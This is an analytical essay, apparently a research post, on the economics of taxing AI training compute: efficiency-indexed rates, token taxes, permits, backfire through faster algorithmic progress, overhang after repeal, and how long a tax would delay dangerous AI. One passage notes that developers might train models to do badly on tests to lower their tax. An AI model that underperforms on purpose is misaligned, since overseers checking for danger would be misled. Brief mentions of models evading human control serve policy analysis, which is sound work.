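A government could keep the tax on a fixed capability constant by raising the rate as algorithms improve. If efficiency tripled each year, the charge per FLOP would have to triple each year too. Developers that expected this would hurry to finish large runs before each increase, and would have more reason to look for efficient algorithms.

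Basing the rate increase on the industry's average efficiency would also affect competition. Suppose one of four equal developers secretly halves the FLOP it needs for a given model. Average efficiency rises by 25 percent, so the tax rate does too. The innovator's tax falls by 37.5 percent, while each rival's tax rises by 25 percent. The innovator therefore keeps most of the reward for its efficiency and has an added incentive to keep the method secret.

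Lowering the threshold has a more serious drawback. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP that fell by two-thirds a year would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years, close to what Barnett projects for the median compute-intensive innovation by 2028. Many experiments that the original threshold exempted would become taxable. If the tax office instead used MIRI's median catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, the threshold would fall in three years to roughly the compute used to train GPT-2, and universities would have to file tax returns for ordinary research.

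### Taxing all compute, or tokens

Taxing inference along with training would remove the incentive to move computation from training to inference. The tax office wouldn't need to tell the two apart, and it could collect much of the tax from a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But it also finds that the leading AI laboratories don't use most of that compute, so much of the tax would fall on other companies. The tax would also raise the cost of AI-assisted research.

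Irwin and colleagues prefer a tax on tokens. In their website example, halving the FLOP halves a FLOP tax but not a token tax. This assumes that customers don't use the model more when it becomes cheaper to run. If the provider passed on the whole saving and ε were 1.5, customers would buy 2.8 times as many tokens, and the provider would use 41 percent more FLOP than before.

The example also fits their proposal poorly. Their tax is a percentage of what the provider bills, so it falls whenever the price of a token does; only a fixed charge per token would stay the same. After OpenAI's price cut in July 2026, a 10 percent tax on a million tokens of Luna's output would have fallen from about 60 cents to 12 cents.

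Providers could also reduce the number of tokens they report. Irwin and colleagues note that providers can split the same text into tokens in different ways, and that auditors may not be able to see the tokens a model uses for hidden reasoning. They suggest charging a standard amount based on average use when an audit fails, but a commission would have to keep updating the averages. A company that ran an open model on its own computers might avoid the tax altogether.

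Irwin and colleagues are open to combining a token tax with a FLOP tax. The token tax could then provide fairly stable revenue while the FLOP tax discouraged large training runs.

### Permits and a tax on effective compute

A government could cap the total FLOP used for training instead of setting a price, and auction tradable permits up to the cap. Better algorithms would then change the permits' price and the government's revenue, but developers could not respond by using more FLOP than the cap allows.

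Suppose permits add 50 percent to the cost of a FLOP and ε is 0.5. If algorithmic efficiency rises by 50 percent and nothing else changes, developers need so much less compute that the permits become worthless. If ε is instead 1.5, doubling efficiency makes the permits 78 percent more valuable. If demand keeps growing as fast as it has recently, permits would probably keep some value in either case. Developers could still use efficiency gains to train more capable models, as they do under the chip controls, so a government concerned about capability would have to issue fewer permits each year.

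A tax on effective compute, Q, would follow capability more closely. If t is the tax on each unit, effective compute costs

p/A + t.

A developer that uses a better algorithm to train the same model with fewer FLOP still spends less on chips, but its tax bill no longer falls.

In the earlier example, with an ε of 0.5, a 1 percent efficiency gain was worth $10 million to a developer without a tax and $12.2 million under a 50 percent FLOP tax. If the government instead sets t at half the original cost of effective compute, the gain is worth $8.2 million. This tax gives the developer less reason to improve its algorithms than it would have without a tax, because it trains less and has fewer FLOP to save.

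The next table compares these designs for a developer whose algorithms become twice as efficient. Each design initially adds 50 percent to the cost of training, ε is 0.5 and the market doesn't grow.

| Design | Change in revenue | Change in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP tax at a constant rate | −29% | +41% |
| FLOP tax whose rate doubles with efficiency | +22% | +22% |
| Tax on effective compute | +22% | +22% |
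| Fixed number of auctioned permits | −100% | +73% |

Doubling the tax rate per FLOP gives the same result as taxing effective compute because effective compute is FLOP multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. But the incentives differ if the tax office uses an industry average for A, because a developer with above-average efficiency then pays less tax than it would if the office measured that developer's efficiency.

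Measuring each developer's own A would be extremely difficult. Developers keep their training methods secret, and Epoch AI's estimate for the whole field is so uncertain that a tax office that started with the right rate could be wrong by a factor of five within a year. The office could infer A from a model's test scores, but then developers would pay less tax if their models did badly on the tests. Some might train their models to do badly on purpose, which would also make the scores less useful to anyone checking whether the models are dangerous.

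## Could the tax leave AI more capable and more dangerous?

In the developer model, the tax always lowers capability, but real research is less predictable. A price shock might prompt a discovery that nobody was looking for, a discovery might spread to developers who pay no tax, or a later government might repeal the tax after algorithms had improved.

### How much efficiency would have to rise

Consider a developer that spends the same amount on training compute with or without the tax. A tax at rate τ divides the number of FLOP it can buy by 1 + τ. Its effective compute ends up higher than it would have been only if

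(A with the tax) / (A without the tax) > 1 + τ.

Under a 50 percent tax, the developer trains with a third fewer FLOP, so its AI ends up more capable only if its algorithms are more than 50 percent more efficient than they would have been without the tax. If efficiency triples every year, ordinary progress produces a 50 percent gain in about 4.4 months. The 20 percent gain needed to offset a 20 percent tax takes two months.

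The developer has to gain these few months on top of the progress it would have made anyway, which is harder than it may seem. The condition also depends on the price that developers actually pay. If chips are scarce and their owners absorb the whole tax, any extra efficiency raises capability, but developers have no new reason to look for it.

If the tax permanently raised the pace of research, it would eventually backfire. If research ran 10 percent faster, after 3.7 years algorithms would be 50 percent more efficient than they would have been without the tax, and the gap would keep growing. A one-off gain of 14 percent, as in the developer model with an ε of 0.5, would never be enough to make the tax backfire.

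A constant tax seems more likely to produce a one-off gain. In the equation that Whitfill and colleagues use, a developer that increases its research effort once gets ahead, then mostly returns to its old rate of improvement within months. Ending up with algorithms 50 percent more efficient would take about 53 percent more experiment compute, which the tax may have made more expensive.

The equation could be wrong if AI systems do much of the research. Better algorithms would then let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, so a small lead could grow. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that only experiment compute limits progress. But the same feedback could make the tax less likely to backfire, because a tax that lowers capability at first would leave the developer with less capable AI researchers.

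### A rough calculation

Popp estimated that the elasticity of energy patents with respect to energy prices was about 0.35. If efficiency research responded to the price of compute in the same way, a 50 percent tax would increase it by 15 percent. But if the tax also covers experiments and the developer has a fixed budget for them, the developer can buy a third less experiment compute. If the pace of research is proportional to the square root of experiment compute, this slows research by 18 percent. Together, the two effects slow progress by about 6 percent (1.15 × 0.82 ≈ 0.94).

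Efficiency would then rise about 2.8-fold in the first year instead of threefold. If λ/β is 0.95, as in the earlier example for OpenAI, algorithmic efficiency eventually settles 11 percent below where it would have been. Effective compute falls by 41 percent, compared with 33 percent from the smaller training budget alone.

The result changes sign easily. With these fixed budgets, a 50 percent tax multiplies the pace of research by 1.5 to the power of the patent-style elasticity minus the compute exponent. The tax therefore speeds up research if the elasticity is larger than the exponent and slows it down if it is smaller. The table shows the initial change in pace under this tax.

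| Elasticity of efficiency research | Experiments exempt | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +4% | −8% | −15% | −22% |
| 0.35 | +15% | +2% | −6% | −13% |
| 0.70 | +33% | +18% | +8% | 0 |

The tax backfires only if research speeds up enough for algorithms to settle 50 percent ahead. If β is 0.53, which goes with a λ of 0.5, the pace has to start out 24 percent higher. Only the 33 percent entry is large enough, although smaller increases would be enough if ideas got harder to find more slowly.

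Neither number can be safely applied to AI. Popp's elasticity describes energy's share of patents, and 15 percent more research may not make algorithms improve 15 percent faster. If the pace of improvement also rose only with the square root of research effort, it would fall by 12 percent instead of 6. The calculation is also generous in assuming that the tax prompts extra efficiency research. Energy bills usually rise with energy prices, but the developer here has a fixed compute bill, so the developer model predicts no extra research.

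The square root is also an assumption. It gives compute a weight of 0.5, the same weight that *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* assumes. Losing a third of experiment compute would slow research by 11 percent if the weight were 0.3 and by 25 percent if it were 0.7.

### Research that developers may have neglected

The tax would be more likely to backfire if developers had been ignoring good ideas. Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that they have in *Cruxes for overhang*, an AI Impacts essay on whether limiting training compute would lead to rapid progress later. A laboratory that couldn't train larger models might move staff to algorithmic research, but he suspects that people can't switch so easily. It might also move money, but he doesn't think a lack of money limits the research. Otherwise, algorithmic progress would speed up only if the laboratory had been making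 much less of it than it could have, and he asks why a laboratory would do that.

A commenter replied that developers find the easy gains anyway but put little effort into the harder ones, because rapidly growing compute is a surer way to get results. Researchers who expect twice as much compute for the next model look for ways to use it. If they expected no increase, they might look for a fundamentally more efficient method, and that method might also work better in large runs.

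The commenter gave several reasons to think this was plausible. Laboratories hadn't replaced the Transformer with RWKV, a design that needs less computation to run, and they had been slow to adopt low-precision arithmetic. Their researchers were looking for modest improvements that were likely to work rather than enormous ones that were unlikely to. Stein-Perlman answered that he would be surprised if searching for more efficient methods was the better way to find methods that scale but laboratories weren't already doing it. He asked for evidence and said contrary opinions from people at major laboratories would change his mind.

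The commenter's examples are weak evidence about a tax on training FLOP. RWKV saves computation mainly when a model is running, as the commenter acknowledged, and low-precision arithmetic doesn't reduce the FLOP count. Still, the claim about cautious researchers has some support. Epoch AI suggests that labs short of compute try risky "moonshots", while leading labs may stick to proven methods because a failure in a much larger training run costs more.

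But many of the most important discoveries came from companies with plenty of compute. Epoch AI's examples are modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, which it credits to OpenAI and Google. An article in The Wire China argues that if having less compute really led to better innovation, startups with few chips would be ahead. The comparison is a little unfair, because startups usually have less money and fewer researchers too. A rich laboratory that suddenly faced higher compute prices would still have its money and researchers.

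Discovering efficient methods may itself require a lot of compute. Heim and Huang argue in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* that DeepSeek probably needed its large clusters to develop its methods by trial and error. If they are right, the developers with the strongest reason to save compute may be the least able to discover efficient methods.

A neglected discovery could still cause backfire for a while, so that a tax raises capability at first and lowers it later. Suppose a 50 percent tax leads a developer to a method that triples efficiency, a year before anyone would have found it without the tax. For that year, the developer has a third fewer FLOP than it would have had without the tax, but twice the effective compute. After that, it would have had the method even without the tax, so the tax leaves it with a third less effective compute.

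### Discoveries that spread to untaxed developers

A developer that pays no tax loses no compute, so it gets the full benefit of any better method it learns from a taxed rival. Even an improvement of less than 50 percent would leave it ahead of where it would have been without the tax.

DeepSeek's discoveries similarly spread from a company short of chips to companies with many more. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could use them to train more powerful models, unless they had already made the same discoveries in private. If only the United States taxed training compute, developers abroad could likewise train more powerful models using algorithms discovered by American companies.

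But the world's most capable model might still be weaker than it would have been without the tax. Suppose a 50 percent tax makes American algorithms 14 percent more efficient, and a foreign rival copies them immediately. The American developer's effective compute falls by 24 percent and the rival's rises by 14 percent. The rival can then pass the level the American developer would have reached without the tax only if it already had more than about 88 percent of that effective compute. A company with a twentieth of the leader's compute would gain from the better algorithms but remain far behind.

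Copying also takes time, though sometimes only months. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. During that time, a copier has to work out which details matter and complete its own training run, which might take three months, while the leader keeps improving.

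Secrecy slows copying further. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. They think new methods now spread mainly when employees change companies. A tax would give each developer even more reason to keep its methods secret, because competitors without them would pay more for each extra FLOP they needed.

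A tax that held the leader back could also hurt followers. Epoch AI guesses that training on a better model's output can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold. If taxed leaders released less capable models, followers would have worse models to learn from, which could offset part of their gains from better algorithms.

A company can also take its discoveries abroad. Faivre and Cen warn that firms may move ownership of their intellectual property abroad as well as their training, and Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that relocation is an objection even to their own token tax. If a developer moved after spending several years improving efficiency, it would keep the better algorithms and stop paying the tax.

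### Repeal and the compute overhang

The condition for backfire becomes much easier to meet if the government repeals the tax. The developer can then buy as many FLOP per dollar as before, so any remaining efficiency gain from the tax makes it more capable than if the tax had never existed.

In the developer model with an ε of 0.5, immediate repeal of a 50 percent tax would raise effective compute by 22 percent, to 7 percent above the untaxed level. If training compute normally grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the 22 percent jump equals less than a month of ordinary progress.

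Stein-Perlman goes further, saying that the worry about compute overhang clearly doesn't apply to policies that raise the cost of compute. This seems too strong, since repeal can lower the cost overnight, but he is probably right that an ordinary tax leaves little room for a sudden jump in training compute. A prohibitive tax could leave room for a much larger jump. If developers had kept their runs at 10²⁴ FLOP to avoid a very high tax rate when they would otherwise have used 10²⁶, repeal could allow a hundredfold increase. Even without better algorithms, that increase would equal about 20 months of growth in effective compute.

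It is unclear whether developers could use all of it. Stein-Perlman says they might catch up to where they would have been without the limit, or they might resume progress at the old rate from where the limit had left them. He expects something in between. A developer learns things from a 10²⁷ FLOP run that would help with a 10²⁸ FLOP run a year later. Better models also bring in revenue, investment and talented staff, so a developer that had gone without them would find it harder to catch up.

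Other technologies provide little evidence of such jumps. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examined several hundred graphs of technological progress and found only one case in which an outside event stopped progress and faster growth followed. The Second World War stopped attempts at the land speed record in 1939, while engineers kept improving aircraft engines. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds then rose rapidly for two years but didn't quite return to the earlier trend.

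AI Impacts suggests that overhang is rare partly because governments seldom remove restrictions completely. Investors and researchers may also leave a field after a ban, and companies may stop improving an input once its main customers buy less of it. The last reason seems relevant to chips, since a tax that reduced demand for AI training would probably lead manufacturers to invest less in making chips for it.

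A reader replying on AI Impacts argued that AI may be different because compute may be the limit on progress and will keep getting cheaper during a pause. This is especially plausible for a tax on training alone, because developers would still buy chips for inference and could quickly move many of them to training after repeal. The search for precedents also focused more on halts and bans than on taxes, and governments sometimes reverse technology policies quickly, as Washington did with its H20 chip restrictions in 2025.

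Whether developers expect repeal could matter more than any of these precedents. If they did, they could postpone their largest training runs, save the money and continue their research. Those savings would make the jump larger than the developer model predicts. Lowering the tax rate gradually would give developers less reason to wait.

### More developers reaching dangerous capabilities

A tax could make AI more dangerous even if the best models became less capable. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects that help explain how. They treat a model's performance as a function of how much its developer spends on training compute, and ask what happens as each dollar buys more performance.

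Cheaper chips and better algorithms both contribute to two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer can train a better model on the same budget. Ho and colleagues measure algorithmic progress in two corresponding ways, by the fall in compute needed to reach a given capability and by the rise in capability at a given amount of compute.

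Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities, such as designing biological weapons or evading human control, to appear first in models from the developers that spend the most on compute. Smaller developers can reproduce those capabilities later as costs fall. By then the leaders usually have better models, so they may keep their advantage.

A tax that applies only above a threshold changes the balance between these effects. Suppose a leading developer could reach some dangerous capability today, and a smaller developer has a hundredth of its compute and pays no tax. If their budgets stay the same and efficiency triples each year, the smaller developer reaches the capability after 4.2 years. If a 50 percent tax makes everyone's algorithms 14 percent more efficient, the leader reaches the capability three months later and the smaller developer reaches it six weeks earlier. The gap falls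 from 4.2 years to 3.8.

Governments could use that gap to prepare. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call it a critical period, when the first developer can warn officials and help build defenses before less responsible people have the same capability. For example, the leader's model might find software vulnerabilities before weaker models could exploit them. But some threats may still favor the attacker. If a model helps someone design a poison, even a better model may not find an antidote, because that can be harder than designing the poison.

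The risk from a tax therefore depends on whose models are dangerous. If people worry mainly that the most capable system will escape human control, delaying the leader by three months is useful, although the delay alone doesn't make the system safer. If they worry about terrorists training a specialized model, the tax does harm by giving them access six weeks sooner. A tax that covered both developers would delay both by three months in this example, but it would be harder to enforce and more expensive for universities and small firms.

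When the leading developers are near the performance ceiling on a task, better algorithms mainly widen access to it. Computer programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so better algorithms can hardly improve the leaders' results but still make the task cheaper for others. If a dangerous capability has a similar ceiling, a leader's larger budget will eventually give it little advantage in that capability, though the leader might still be able to run more copies of its model for defense.

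The access effect could also be weaker than the example suggests, because scale-dependent methods help smaller developers less, as Gundlach and colleagues point out. The example assumed that a 14 percent gain was equally useful to both developers, which is more realistic for methods that work at any size.

Better algorithms would also make rules based on training compute less reliable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls algorithmic progress the most widely discussed structural threat to such rules, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) names it as a core difficulty in checking whether countries comply. If the tax sped up such progress, inspectors would have to look for smaller training runs, which countries could hide more easily. This would happen eventually without a tax, so the harm from the tax would depend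 on how much sooner it happened.

Training compute may also be a poor measure of dangers that arise when people use a model. A developer that trains less can use the freed chips to run more copies of an existing model. If the danger comes from millions of copies working together, the developer could become more dangerous even though Q, which counts only training, has fallen.

### How much delay the tax would gain

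The main argument for accepting these risks is that a tax would delay dangerous AI. In the discussion of *Updating my AI timelines*, a LessWrong post, one person expected a tax on AI chips to have a fairly straightforward effect on how soon dangerous systems arrive. Another replied that effective compute was doubling more than once a year, so even a worldwide surtax of 100 percent would delay them by only months.

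The arithmetic supports the second person's view. With a fixed budget, a 100 percent surtax halves the compute a developer can buy, and the developer makes up the loss once effective compute has doubled. The table gives the delay for several tax rates, assuming the tax doesn't change the pace of algorithmic progress.

| Tax rate | Delay if compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold a year | Delay if only efficiency grows, threefold a year |
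|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 months | 2.0 months |
| 50% | 1.8 months | 4.4 months |
| 100% | 3.1 months | 7.6 months |
| 900% | 10 months | 25 months |

These figures change somewhat depending on how research responds to the tax. If the 50 percent tax left algorithms 14 percent more efficient, the delay would shrink from 1.8 months to 1.2 in the faster case and from 4.4 to 3.0 in the slower one. If more expensive experiments left algorithms 11 percent less efficient, the delay would grow to 2.3 and 5.7 months. So the tax would still cause a delay even if it made algorithms more efficient, though a very short one.

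Others in the forum discussion thought a delay of a few months would still be substantial, and that a government trying to delay AI could choose a stronger tax. The post's author thought far stricter controls on chips were plausible, and saw more than a 10 percent chance that governments would cut the largest developers' effective compute by over 99 percent. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a 99 percent cut amounts to a delay of about 20 months, provided that growth then continues at its normal rate.

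A sustained slowdown in compute growth would have a much larger effect. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, under OpenAI's spending projections, AI agents that can complete month-long software tasks with 80 percent reliability arrive seven years later than they would on the historical trend. The delay is longer for harder tasks because they take more years of progress to reach, and the slower rate applies for more of that time.

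A government would have to raise the tax rate every year to produce a similar slowdown. For example, halving compute growth on a logarithmic scale would cut it from fivefold a year to about 2.2-fold. If companies kept the budgets that would have paid for fivefold growth, the tax would have to reach about 124 percent after one year, 400 percent after two and 1,000 percent after three. At such rates, companies would have very strong reasons to evade the tax, move abroad or campaign for its repeal.

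A short delay could still be valuable if it came at the right time. Stein-Perlman thinks safety researchers would learn more from an extra month when they have access to models close to the dangerous ones than from an extra month much earlier. But a tax that developers have already adjusted to doesn't add a new delay when those models arrive. Each subsequent system arrives somewhat later than it would have without the tax, and researchers get the same extra time only if they use the whole period to prepare.

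The delay would also shrink if AI made progress faster. If effective compute throughout the field started growing twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, a speedup similar to the one METR estimated at Anthropic, the 100 percent surtax would delay a given capability by about six and a half weeks instead of three months.
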